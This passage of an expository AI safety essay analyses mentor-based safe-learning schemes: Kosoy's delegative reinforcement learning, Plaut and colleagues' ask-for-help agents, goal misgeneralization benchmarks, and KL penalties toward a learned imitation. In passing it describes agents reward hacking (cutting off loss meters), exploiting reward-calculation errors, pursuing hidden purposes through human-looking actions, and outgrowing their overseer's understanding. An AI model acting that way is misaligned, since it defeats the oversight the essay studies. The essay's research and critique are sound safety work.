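Kosoy's guarantee has become false. Its bound on regret shrinks to zero as the planning horizon grows, but the agent's actual regret approaches 0.9. The theorem does not limit the loss once the agent reaches a state where the mentor is unsafe. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee would have remained true here but become uninformative.

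Mentor drift can cause the same failure on a grid that never changes, because in the 2019 paper the mentor's policy depends only on the current state. The designers could add the veteran's level of practice to the state, but she would then have to be sane even in states where she is badly out of practice.

### A mentor who is safe but less skilled

The result is much less sensitive to the other half of the definition. Suppose there are 10 actions and the veteran never enters a trap, but her chance of choosing the optimal action drops from just over 0.1 to just over 0.001. The quantity 1/ε + A then rises from 20 to 1,010, a factor of 50.5. The regret bound depends on the fourth root of this quantity, so it rises by a factor of only about 2.7. The main term in the delegation bound depends on the three-quarters power, so it rises by a factor of about 19.

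The decline also makes Kosoy's condition on the planning horizon 100 times stricter in this case, so the theorem's guarantee might now require an agent to plan over a million steps instead of 10,000. This loss is gradual, and a longer planning horizon can make up for it. An agent whose mentor is a hundred times less likely to find the best action needs some extra time and must ask many more questions, but it can lose everything if the mentor acquires a single fatal habit.

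The loss is gradual only if the designers have allowed for the veteran's decline. They set the block length and the threshold for discarding hypotheses partly according to ε, and the agent's list must include her policy as she declines. If they assumed an ε of 0.1 and hers has fallen to 0.001, those settings are wrong for her.

Preparing for new states can increase Ξ more than having a less capable mentor does. Suppose that each of ten proposed controllers might be safe or dangerous, independently of the others. Covering every combination takes 1,024 hypotheses, which makes Ξ about 20,000 times as large as it is with two hypotheses, if everything else stays the same. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, such as ones that depend on the number of states and actions, but leaves them for future work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the result in *New paper* (2019),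 saying that these models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions, but that Kosoy believes they already capture some of the most essential features of the problem.

### The reactor and the diary

A commenter on the research agenda that Kosoy published online in July 2018 had already asked why anyone should assume there is a mentor who can avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take optimal ones. To judge which actions are catastrophic, the mentor would have to understand much of the AI's own decision-making, including its model of the world.

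Kosoy agreed that there was a problem and traced it to what people keep in their heads. A veteran halfway through a repair remembers which lines she has checked and why she left one open. If an agent imitates her perfectly up to that moment and then hands over to her, she receives the half-finished repair without those thoughts and can't carry on as she would have done. She may therefore be sane when she works alone but not when she works with the agent. In theory, one could reconstruct the missing thoughts from the history of actions and observations, but the computation is intractable.

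Kosoy's solution was to have the mentor record as much of their reasoning as possible in a diary. The diary is part of the environment, and the designers might build in the assumption that writing in it has no side effects on the world. An agent that learns to behave like the mentor at their best would then also write in the diary, so the mentor could read it before taking over.

The commenter replied that this dealt with only part of the difficulty, because the AI also changes the world. For example, it might be carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor when the mentor doesn't understand how reactors work. The AI could write the plan in the diary first, but the commenter said that would be essentially the same as transparency, the general aim of making an AI's reasoning visible to people. Kosoy accepted the comparison, but thought it interesting that the transparency wouldn't require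 a separate technique. The mentor would not build a reactor without seeing an explanation of reactors, so the agent wouldn't either.

Kosoy's reply fits the way the algorithm works. Since the diary is part of the state, a building site with a blank diary and the same site with a full explanation are two different states. The mentor would never start building while the diary is blank. Once the agent has learned this, starting work in that state fails its check, and it can't go ahead until the explanation exists. The mentor's reluctance to do things they don't understand therefore limits this agent, unlike the one that added forty controllers one by one. The limit takes effect before there is a reactor, while refusing is still a safe choice.

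But the mentor now has to be sane for every diary the agent might leave, including a clear and convincing one that is wrong. The agent gains nothing by luring the mentor into a trap, since it would lose its own future reward. It could still make an honest mistake about how reactors behave and explain it clearly in the diary, and a mentor who can't find the mistake would start building the reactor.

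It is also unclear who would write the explanation. If writing in the diary is an action like any other, the agent can write only what the mentor might have written, and a mentor who has never studied physics is very unlikely to produce a correct account of a reactor. If the agent thinks the mentor could never write one, it will delegate the writing to the mentor, who can't do it. If it thinks this is merely improbable, the correct explanation will pass the check, but so will countless false ones that the mentor was just as likely to write. Kosoy describes the agent as emulating a "best case" version of the mentor, which suggests somebody who has had time to learn the subject, but the theorem is about the mentor the agent actually has.

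A diary suits reactors better than power grids, because a reactor takes years to build and the mentor has time to read. On the year-eight grid, a fault may spread through forty controllers in seconds, so the diary would need to have taught the veteran how the controllers behave long before the fault occurs. Experiments, rather than theorems, would have to show whether experts can learn that much from a stronger machine. The diary would help even less with skills she has lost through lack of practice.

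The commenter therefore seems to have had the stronger argument. Kosoy may have found a reason for the agent to explain itself, which is valuable, but the scheme still works only if the mentor understands the explanation. Kosoy hoped for a formal analysis of the diary, but the 2019 paper doesn't include one.

### Treating confusion as a trap

Kosoy's framework has another way to deal with a mentor who doesn't understand the situation. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, some states are "corrupt", meaning that neither the mentor nor the reward signal is reliable there. In later comments, Kosoy gives the example of a state in which something has scrambled a person's brain so that they give high rewards. The algorithm needs only a small change to handle corrupt states. Under each hypothesis, the designers replace them with a single inescapable state that has zero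 reward, which the agent then avoids like any other trap.

Designers could treat a grid that the veteran doesn't understand as corrupt. In the three-state example, the agent would then regard the new grid as no better than the dead one. It would stay on the old grid and earn 0.6 a day instead of 0.9, a small sacrifice to avoid a permanent blackout.

However, the mentor must also never enter a corrupt state. On the old grid, the veteran switches a fifth of the time, and switching now leads to corruption, so she is no longer sane even there. For the agent to protect her from grids she doesn't understand, she must already avoid every step that leads to one. This is hard with a single switch. With forty controllers, added one at a time, she may have no idea which one will take the grid beyond her understanding. The post describes its requirement as "still unrealistic for humans in the real world",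 particularly because it assumes a mentor who can already avoid any catastrophe.

Kosoy then weakened the requirement. MIRI describes a variant in which the agent can prevent catastrophes that the mentor could not prevent alone. This variant divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe looms, and safe ones, where somebody has averted it. In dangerous states, the mentor may have a small chance, δ, of causing or suffering a disaster at each step.

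In Kosoy's example, averting the catastrophe takes a plan made up of n binary choices, and carrying out a wrong plan is fatal. The mentor moves among the plans at random. With n = 20 there are more than a million plans, so the catastrophe will almost certainly happen before the mentor finds the right one. But when the mentor reaches a complete plan, they carry it out with probability ε if it is right and with a much smaller probability δ if it is wrong. The agent has a short list of candidate plans, so, roughly speaking, it can go straight to each one and let the mentor decide whether to carry it out.

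The mentor in this example is hopeless at finding good plans but very good at recognising them. The approach would help a veteran who can no longer design the grid herself but can still judge a design, though not one who can't tell whether 300 switching steps are sound.

The mentor also has to be sane again once the danger has passed. Kosoy notes that this condition could hold trivially. The agent might set up other agents to run things and then destroy itself, after which nothing it could have done, or the mentor could have done through it, would have any effect. On a grid like that, the veteran could neither cause nor prevent a blackout, so she would still count as sane under this condition.

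### Staying close to the mentor, or to the mentor's beliefs

Kosoy has also suggested keeping the agent's behaviour statistically close to the mentor's. If the mentor loses long-term value only slowly, any policy that differs little enough from the mentor's also loses it slowly. This would protect against gradual corruption as well as sudden disasters.

In a simple version of this idea, the agent may make any whole course of events at most five times as likely as it would be under the mentor. If the mentor would cause a blackout within a year with probability 0.001, the agent's probability is at most 0.005. The limit also applies to agent-caused shift. The veteran would add forty controllers in a row with probability about 10⁻²⁸, so the agent's probability of doing so is at most about 5 × 10⁻²⁸. The agent would in effect never build the grid that she can't run, so it would also forgo that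 grid's benefits.

It is important that the limit applies to the whole course of events. If the agent could multiply the probability of each step by five, it could raise the chance of adding the next controller from 0.2 to 1 every time, and all forty would be certain to appear. A commenter under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* warns of this problem with quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from the best few of the things a person might do. Doing this once, over a long-term policy, gives a slightly lucky imitation of a person, but repeating it at every step might produce an intelligence that pursues its own purposes through a series of human-looking actions.

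Kosoy's most radical suggestion is to define sanity by what the mentor believes about the environment, whatever the environment is really like. The mentor would then need to avoid only actions that look like traps to them. Kosoy has proved, for a related setting, that the agent achieves nearly the best expected outcome according to the mentor's beliefs. Kosoy concedes that this is worse than doing well in the real world, but points out that, from the mentor's point of view, building such an agent is the best available strategy.

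This version makes the assumption much easier to satisfy, but the guarantee, which could previously become false, can now remain true without preventing disaster. Suppose the veteran is wrongly 99% sure that switching is the safe action on the new grid. By her beliefs, switching is worth about 0.89 a day and holding about 0.01. An agent that switches has no regret by that standard, even though it leaves the grid dead.

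The result would be more useful if it used the beliefs she held in year one, when she decided to install the agent. If she had foreseen then that she would one day lose track of the grid, an agent that performed well according to those beliefs would take the danger into account, protecting the grid however confused she later became. If the possibility had never occurred to her, the guarantee would not cover it.

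### Dai on human judgement in new situations

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, makes a broader argument against relying on a human mentor. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to fool them. Dai sees no reason to think human values are free of similar problems. People developed their moral judgement in a narrow range of circumstances, and even a well-meaning AI could give them new powers or put them in new situations faster than their judgement can adapt.

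Dai suspects that people behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and badly in the situations surrounding it. If so, researchers shouldn't start by assuming that humans are safe and then try to show that each more powerful AI built with human help is also safe.

For Kosoy's scheme, this problem is more fundamental than a veteran opening the wrong breaker. If the reward comes from human judgement, a failure of judgement changes what counts as a trap. The regret bound could still hold while the agent collected a reward that no longer had much to do with anything worth wanting.

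One person replied that moral instinct is the real safeguard. If somebody's grand theory of society calls for killing a class of people, their gut feeling that this is wrong should stop them. Dai answered with the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures who seem to be sentient. Moral instinct is little help in deciding whether it is wrong to switch the game off, or whether it helps to save a copy first if nobody plans to run it again. Leaving the game on isn't automatically the cautious choice, because if the creatures don't matter, it could waste a lot of resources that people might have put to better use. This is a problem for any scheme in which the mentor needs to know at least one safe action.

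Another researcher trusted explicit reasoning more. People can often tell when they are in an unfamiliar situation, and careful reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, given enough time and friendly discussion, but said it can often be wrong before then. An extremely persuasive but mistaken argument is much like an adversarial example. Instinct and reasoning can check each other, but they can also both be wrong in the same direction. The researcher largely agreed about persuasive arguments, but still thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, given the record of explicit reasoning.

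That record is encouraging, but people built it up slowly and usually had time to see a mistake and correct it. The veteran could probably learn to run the new grid too, if she had ten years and several harmless faults to learn from. An agent that changes the grid every month doesn't give her that time. Dai's point about speed is therefore harder to answer than the comparison with machine learning, and it holds even if human judgement isn't especially fragile.

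Researchers also disagreed about priorities. One accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, but thought the available solutions had little in common with those for machine-learning systems, and preferred to keep working on making an AI try to do what its users want. Another view was that researchers who improve safety step by step, as AI becomes more capable, can leave this problem until later. Dai replied that they should at least acknowledge that somebody will have to solve it. Postponing it is risky if the AI is already changing the situations in which people will have to judge the solution.

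Kosoy answered that failures of judgement beyond what a person can comprehend are a special case of corrupt states, and that they need much more work. This places the problem within the theory, but the theory requires a mentor who never leaves the sensible region, and Dai suspected that this region is hard to define.

Dai also proposed a different kind of mentor, a detailed computer emulation of a person's brain, living among friends in a familiar virtual world where nobody can manipulate them and nothing changes too fast. An AI could aim to do what such idealised people would want after long reflection. Running the emulation would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would start by learning from ordinary people. If those people later became corrupted, a sufficiently powerful AI could stop relying on them and work out the idealised people's wishes directly.

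One critic said that people who face a situation may judge it better than idealised people thinking about it from far away. Another researcher replied that the idealised people could seek out any experience they thought would improve their judgement, and the critic accepted this. In the grid example, an idealised veteran could study the forty controllers for as many years as she liked before answering. She would be an excellent mentor, but nobody can build her yet, and the agent would have to predict her answers by learning only from the real veteran.

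Kosoy's later work also relies less on the mentor's judgement at each step. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a hypothetical method, Physicalist Superimitation, meant to learn a user's values reliably and then act on them. An agent that had learned in year one what the veteran cares about might not need her to understand the grid in year eight. If it had misunderstood her, though, she would have trouble noticing.

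## The agent that asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar

Kosoy's 2019 proof assumes a world with finitely many states and a list of complete hypotheses about that world, one of which is true. No grid company could write that list, and a real grid never returns to exactly the same state. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states and replace the list with the assumption that the mentor's choice in one state is a fair guide to what to do in a very similar state. Their agent asks for help when it has never asked about a situation similar enough to its current one. It aims only to do about as well as its mentor, so the mentor can be far from perfect.

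A sensible trainee would follow much the same rule. But the rule doesn't account for situations that are new to the mentor as well as the agent.

### How the agent decides what is familiar

The agent describes each situation with n numbers, so a state is a point in n-dimensional space and the distance between two points measures how different they are. Suppose two numbers describe the grid, its load and its share of wind power, and the only actions are "hold" and "switch". The agent keeps a file of states it has asked about, with the veteran's answers. It also has a default learner, an ordinary algorithm that predicts what the mentor would do and ignores the possibility of catastrophe. Each step then goes as follows:

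1. The default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its file for the nearest state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state lies within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. If not, the agent asks the mentor, does what she chooses, and adds the state and her answer to the file.

Suppose the file shows the veteran switching at load 0.500 and wind share 0.300, and the grid is now at 0.504 and 0.303, which is 0.005 away. With ε = 0.01, if the default learner proposes switching, the agent switches without asking for help. If the learner proposes holding, and the nearest "hold" on file is 0.02 away, the agent asks for help.

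The default learner needs training, so the agent also asks the mentor on randomly chosen steps, whatever the state. When the state is familiar, the agent still takes its own proposed action and uses the answer only to train the learner. In the version that Plaut and colleagues write out in full, the learner is a weighted vote among candidate policies. Each time the answer to a random question shows that a policy is wrong, the learner divides that policy's weight by e, about 2.7.

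The similarity assumption is called local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action in s. Then some constant L satisfies, for all states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

With L = 2 and a distance of 0.005, using the veteran's answer from the nearby state adds at most one percentage point to the risk. The main theorem applies the same condition to the probabilities of the next state. The agent needs to know how to measure the distance to its nearest precedent, but it doesn't need to know L.

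Whether the assumption holds depends on how the world is represented in numbers. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good representation would have to place the two spots far apart.

### What the theorem guarantees

Over T steps, Theorem 10 gives these bounds, where C is an unspecified constant:

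regret ≤ C × L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

expected questions ≤ C × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ])

Here d measures how complex the class of possible mentor policies is, and σ measures how spread out the next state is. D, the diameter of the visited states, is the greatest distance between any two of them, and E[Dⁿ] is the expected value of its n-th power. Because the exponent on T is below 1, the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero as T grows, if the other terms stay constant.

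For the two-number grid and a million steps, Plaut and colleagues would set ε at T^(−1/3), which is 0.01. The number of questions scales as T^(5/6), which, ignoring constant factors, gives 100,000 questions, or one every ten steps. For a trillion steps, it gives 10 billion, or one every hundred steps. If each step lasts a minute, a million steps take almost two years, and the veteran answers roughly 144 questions a day.

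The proof bounds the total harm by multiplying the number of mistakes by the harm each can do. Over a million steps, the default learner proposes something other than the mentor's choice on the order of 10 × (d log T + 1/σ) times. Each mistake does at most 0.01 × L of harm, because the agent acts on a proposal only when a precedent lies within ε = 0.01. The total harm is on the order of 0.1 × L × (d log T + 1/σ). Over a longer horizon the learner makes more mistakes, but ε is smaller, and the harm per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes grows, so the total shrinks towards zero.

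The regret bound per step shrinks slowly. If C, L, d and σ all equal 1, the bound over a million steps is about 1.5 million, which is uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed a million anyway. Over a trillion steps, the bound is about 0.29 a step. More dimensions make the results much worse. If a thousand numbers described the grid, which isn't many, the agent would ask on about 99% of a million steps under the same formula. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds barely improve on asking constantly when n is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that giving the agent data at the start could improve the bounds significantly.

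The result still improves on what one could expect in general. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent either keeps asking its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the mentor could certainly avoid catastrophe and local generalization holds. An agent can avoid both outcomes only under further assumptions, the most important of which concerns the mentor.

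### Where the fixed mentor comes in

In this theory the veteran's policy depends only on the state. An imaginary adversary chooses the policy and the rest of the environment before the first step. Whenever the agent asks, the veteran answers according to that policy. The policy must also belong to a class that the agent knows in advance, so some policy in the class has to match every answer she gives. This assumption keeps the default learner's mistakes rare. Without it, the usual bounds on mistakes grow roughly as the square root of T, which Plaut and colleagues note is too fast for their final result.

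A veteran who is excellent on the old grid and hopeless on the new one fits the fixed-mentor assumption, provided that the class includes such a policy. The two grids are different states, and a single policy can prescribe good actions in one and terrible actions in the other. A shift caused by the agent therefore doesn't violate the assumption. Mentor drift does, because the assumption requires the mentor's policy to depend only on the state, and this violation makes the guarantee false.

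The algorithm would keep running but behave oddly, because entries in its file never expire. Suppose the answers to 50 random questions have favoured the veteran's old policy over her new one, giving the old one e⁵⁰ times the weight. The agent then needs 50 random answers favouring the new policy before the two have equal weight. If it asks at random on a tenth of steps, that takes about 500 visits to the states where the policies differ. Until then, the agent mostly follows the old policy in familiar states but does whatever she says today in unfamiliar ones.

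This inertia helps if the veteran has become rusty, because her younger self still decides the ordinary cases, but it hurts if she has changed her mind for a good reason. Either way, the unfamiliar cases go to the veteran as she is now, who may be badly out of practice. The agent can then reuse her answer in any state within ε of the one she was asked about.

The theorem could still apply if the veteran's condition were added to the state. "Holds when rested, switches when tired" is a fixed policy if tiredness is one of the state's numbers. But each extra number raises n. Over a million steps, the main factor in both bounds rises from 100,000 with two numbers to about 178,000 with three and 251,000 with four. The agent must also be able to observe each number. A roster shows how many hours the veteran has worked, but nothing on the control panel shows how well she understands the controllers.

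A mentor's lack of practice is as hard to model here as it was with the pessimistic agent. Theorem 10, the result about reward, can't account for it as it stands, because the next state can't depend on who chose the action and so can't record how much practice the mentor has had. An intermediate theorem, which covers only avoiding catastrophe, lets the next state depend on the whole history, including past questions, so it could account for a mentor whose skills fade without practice. Research on learning to defer allows from the start for an expert's accuracy to change.

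### When the agent rebuilds the grid

Suppose the veteran's policy stays the same, but the grid changes so that its two numbers move well outside their old range. The theorem allows this because it doesn't limit the size of the state space. But the bound on the number of questions grows, because it depends on E[Dⁿ].

With n = 2, that part of the bound is T^(5/6) × E[D²]. It grows more slowly than T only if E[D²] grows more slowly than T^(1/6). If the diameter is predictable, this means D must grow more slowly than T^(1/12). Over a trillion steps, T^(1/12) is only 10, so the range of situations could widen less than tenfold in that time. Rare large diameters also add a lot to the bound, because it uses the expected square of D. A 1% chance of a diameter of 100 adds as much as a diameter of 10 that is certain.

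That limit arises partly because Plaut and colleagues simplified the final theorem to make it readable. The more detailed bound behind it allows the diameter D to grow at any rate slower than T^(1/6), which is a factor of 100 over a trillion steps. Designers could allow faster growth by changing the settings. If D grew as T^0.4, a distance threshold of T^(−0.05) and T^0.98 random questions would keep both bounds growing more slowly than T. But in a run of a trillion steps, such an agent would still ask at random on more than half of them, and that share would approach zero only over far longer runs.

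Exceeding the limit removes the guarantee, but it doesn't mean the agent will ask many more questions. The diameter measures how far apart the visited states are, not how much space they fill. Suppose the grid spends a year in a patch of states 0.1 wide, then moves to another patch of the same size, 1,000 away. D² is about a million, but with ε = 0.01, a few hundred well-placed answers would make both patches familiar. The danger is a grid that keeps changing, because if every step takes it more than 0.01 from every state it has visited, the agent asks on every step.

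The regret bound doesn't depend on D, so in theory a grid that wanders into unfamiliar states only takes up more of the veteran operator's time. But the theorem assumes that she answers the thousandth question of the day as reliably as the first, while the organisers of the power-grid competition assumed that an operator could handle about one and a half alarms a day.

The regret bound includes the term 1/σ. The designers fix a baseline distribution over states, such as a uniform one, and whatever happens, the next state's distribution must give no region more than 1/σ times its baseline probability. With σ = 0.1, a region with 1% of the baseline probability can receive at most 10%. Without some such condition, even a rule like "switch when the load exceeds a certain limit" can defeat the learner, because an adversary can keep picking loads ever closer to the limit. Plaut and colleagues can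 drop the condition for some simpler classes of policy, but not for threshold rules like this one.

This condition is hard to meet when the agent rebuilds the grid. Suppose the grid passes through m stages whose states don't overlap. During any one stage, all the probability lies on that stage's states, so the baseline must have given them a probability of at least σ. The m probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so 1/σ is at least m. With n = 2, the regret bound grows more slowly than T only if 1/σ grows more slowly than T^(1/6), which is again a factor of 100 over a trillion steps. If the number of stages grows as fast as that, the guarantee about reward fails, as does the one about questions. Again, this doesn't prove that the agent will do badly, but to meet the condition, the designers would have to assign baseline probability in year one to grids that nobody has yet imagined.

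Adding the date to the state doesn't solve mentor drift, for the same reason. Each day becomes a new stage that never returns, so 1/σ grows in proportion to time.

### The veteran's choices and the veteran's own run

Plaut and colleagues use two benchmarks in their proof. The theorem about avoiding catastrophe compares the agent's action with the one the veteran would choose in the same state. Like the pessimistic agent's benchmark, this comparison is made in whatever grid the agent's actions have produced. Theorem 10 compares the agent's total reward with what the veteran would have earned by running the grid herself from the first day.

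Suppose that the agent quickly turns the grid into one that neither it nor the veteran can manage.

| Over 1,000 days | Points |
|---|---|
| The veteran runs the grid alone from day one | 970 |
| The veteran's choices, scored day by day on the agent's grid | 200 |
| The agent | 200 |

The agent has zero regret compared with the mentor's choices on the agent's own grid, but a regret of 770 compared with the mentor's own run. The proof splits the regret of 770 into the harm from being in worse states (here 970 − 200 = 770) and the harm from choosing worse actions in those states (here 200 − 200 = 0).

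The agent can't lower the figure of 970. The veteran's own run depends on the starting state, how the grid responds to actions, and her policy, and the agent's actions affect none of these. So the agent's own changes can't make the guarantee empty. It could still be poor for other reasons, such as rising demand that would have overwhelmed the old grid anyway, or a veteran who was never any good.

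The theorem assumes that a veteran who ran the grid alone for eight years would follow the same policy as one who spent those years answering fewer and fewer of the agent's questions. Mentor drift would make that assumption false, since the first veteran would stay in practice and the second may not. The agent would then be learning from the second veteran while the company compared it with the first.

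The agent can match a run it never sees because it learns only from the veteran's answers and never observes rewards or the probability of catastrophe. Its behaviour is therefore the same whatever the payoffs are, so the bound on harm holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Suppose the payoff is the chance that the next state falls in some set, such as grids with forty controllers. The bound then implies that the agent's chance of landing in that set is close to what it would have been had the veteran chosen the action. By chaining these steps together, Plaut and colleagues show that, at any time, the agent's chance of being in a given set of states differs from the veteran's by at most Δ, the total-harm bound calculated earlier.

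For this particular algorithm, the same step-by-step addition also applies to whole sequences of events. If Δ is 0.02 and the veteran would practically never build a grid with forty controllers, the agent has at most about a 2% chance of ever building one. The agent is therefore unlikely to transform the world in this way. It would also have no reason to, since it sees no reward and can't discover that the new grid carries more power at lower cost.

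Like Kosoy's suggestion, this remedy keeps the agent statistically close to the mentor, but its limit adds to the mentor's probabilities instead of multiplying them. If a veteran would cause a blackout with probability 0.001, the fivefold limit allows the agent a probability of 0.005, while an additive limit with Δ = 0.02 allows 0.021. The additive limit protects only weakly against rare disasters until Δ is very small, and with all the constants set to 1, Δ is still about 0.29 after a trillion steps.

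Imitation therefore deals with agent-caused shift mainly by giving up the benefits of change. The agent saves the veteran's time, but it has no systematic way to run the grid better than she would. If the states it visits still spread out, that is probably because her own policy would have spread them too, and a faithful imitator would follow that policy even to a grid she couldn't run. The benchmark doesn't require this caution, since an agent that rebuilt the grid and earned 990 points would easily meet it. But the theorem provides no method for finding such an improvement safely.

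### Asking for help in new game levels

All these results assume that the agent measures distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem. Suppose the forty controllers affect neither load nor wind share. In year eight, a fault can then look almost identical to one the agent asked about in year one. The agent finds that precedent 0.004 away, doesn't ask, and repeats the year-one answer, which was right for the grid as it was then.

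*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this problem using CoinRun, a computer game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and agents trained the usual way ran past it to the right-hand wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent stays competent but has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

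Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask a helper for its next action and ran each method on 1,000 randomly generated levels. Five of the methods asked for help when the agent's action probabilities showed that it was unsure. All five did better than the agent acting alone, even when it asked very rarely. But the agent mostly asked after it had missed the coin and reached the wall. It seldom asked when it met a coin in the middle of the level, though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

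They then tried an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, which learns to enclose familiar observations in the smallest possible sphere and scores new ones by their distance from its centre. This is similar to the distance rule in the theorem. The detector did better than the first five methods when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene, but only barely better when it used the raw image. Asking at random did about as well as the detector and clearly better than the other five methods, because random questions came throughout the level and some came early enough to be useful.

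To see how much improvement was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels themselves to decide whether the agent or the helper should act. Both did better than the helper acting alone. The policy that saw the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. This second policy had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay, apparently because the agent's representation contained no information about the coin. During training, the agent had never needed to represent the coin separately from the right-hand wall. A grid agent might ignore its own controllers for the same reason, if they made no difference to reward until the first serious fault.

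A single game is weak evidence, but a much larger test pointed to the same conclusion. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, named after the problem of learning to yield and request control. Its 19 environments are three sets of grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. In each, a novice agent masters a set of training tasks alone, then faces changed tasks with an expert available. At every step of these, it either acts or hands over control. Since it has no access to the expert during training, it has to learn when to ask for help without practising asking.

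The agent loses points for asking. The penalty ranges up to a level at which handing over the whole task earns about zero on average, and a method's score combines its results across the penalties. In the first version of the study, Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 learned policies. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random, at a suitably tuned rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Methods that relied on the novice's own confidence clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments. Policies trained directly on the test tasks, with the expert present, did substantially better than the best ordinary method in 10 environments, so better ways of asking exist.

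Part of the study tested a way to choose a method before the novice meets the real expert. The researchers rehearsed on the training tasks, with the novice playing the expert and a deliberately weakened copy of it playing the novice. Methods chosen with the help of this rehearsal came first in 14 of the 19 environments. That is encouraging for such a simple technique, but the rehearsal depends on having an agent that has mastered the tasks play the expert.

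Far more capable systems still have trouble noticing what they don't know. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested leading AI coding agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous instructions. The agents scored 75–89% when they had all the information, and 4–24% when they had to notice for themselves that something was missing or unclear. Elfeki and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can correct this weakness in judgement, so it may not last.

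Random questions did well in these experiments, and they may have another benefit that the experiments weren't designed to study. An agent that asks only about strange situations never shows its mentor ordinary ones. Random questions include both, which might keep her in practice and reveal whether her answers have changed. The default learner in the theorem asks random questions, but they make up a tenth of the steps in a run of a million steps and only a hundredth in a run of a trillion.

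In both game studies, the helper knew the new levels better than the agent did. The CoinRun helper had trained on levels where the coin had been moved. In YRC-Bench, the experts for the mazes and video games had trained on the test tasks until they stopped improving, and the robot-arm experts were programs written for each task. The studies therefore measured whether an agent asks at the right moment, but not whether anyone can answer. A CoinRun helper trained only on the original levels would presumably have run past the coin too, so asking it for help would have been useless even at the right moment.

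The helpers also couldn't fall behind during the tests. Each task was a separate episode, so an agent couldn't gradually turn one level into another that its helper had never seen, and the helpers were fixed programs, which don't lose skill through lack of use. Danesh and colleagues list simulated experts and short, separate tasks among the limits of their study, but their benchmark lets researchers adjust how competent the experts are. Researchers could train an expert only on the old tasks, or weaken one a little after every hundred episodes, and see which ways of asking still help.

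## Agents held close to a learned copy of their mentor

All the schemes so far consult a living mentor, or a program standing in for one. A less demanding approach is to record what the mentor does, train a model to predict it, and keep the agent close to the model's predictions. Chatbot developers do something similar when they train a language model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to make it earn more reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they typically subtract a penalty for straying from the earlier model, because an agent that only maximised reward might exploit errors in how the reward is calculated. Some developers omit the penalty. For example, *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) drops it when training models to reason, arguing that it may be unnecessary.

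Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) asked in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* whether such a penalty would restrain a much more capable agent. They worry about cases where near-perfect reward is a bad sign. The grid agent, for example, might get a perfect score by cutting off the meters that record lost supply. Even if the veteran would never do that, the penalty may fail to stop the agent once something happens that the copy has never seen.

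### What the penalty measures

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose an observer watches an action and tries to work out whether the agent or the copy chose it. The KL divergence is the average amount of evidence that the agent's actions give in favour of the agent. If p is the agent's probability for an action and q is the copy's, then

KL(agent‖copy) = sum over all actions of p × ln(p/q)

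Suppose the copy predicts that the veteran will hold with probability 0.9 and switch with probability 0.1. An agent that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An agent that always switches has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If the copy gave switching a chance of one in a million, that agent's divergence would be 13.8 nats, and if it gave switching no chance at all, the divergence would be infinite. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every possible next word some probability, though a whole sequence of words can be astronomically unlikely.

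Safety depends on how closely the agent matches the mentor, but the penalty only compares it with the copy. Suppose the veteran never switches, but the copy and the agent both switch 1% of the time. The copy predicts her well, with KL(veteran‖copy) of only 0.01, and the agent matches the copy exactly. Yet KL(agent‖veteran) is infinite because the agent sometimes switches and she never does.

### Why a new event loosens the penalty

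The main theorem assumes an ideal copy that predicts by Solomonoff induction. This method includes every hypothesis a computer could represent, and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. No real computer could carry it out in full, but it is a standard model of careful, open-minded reasoning.

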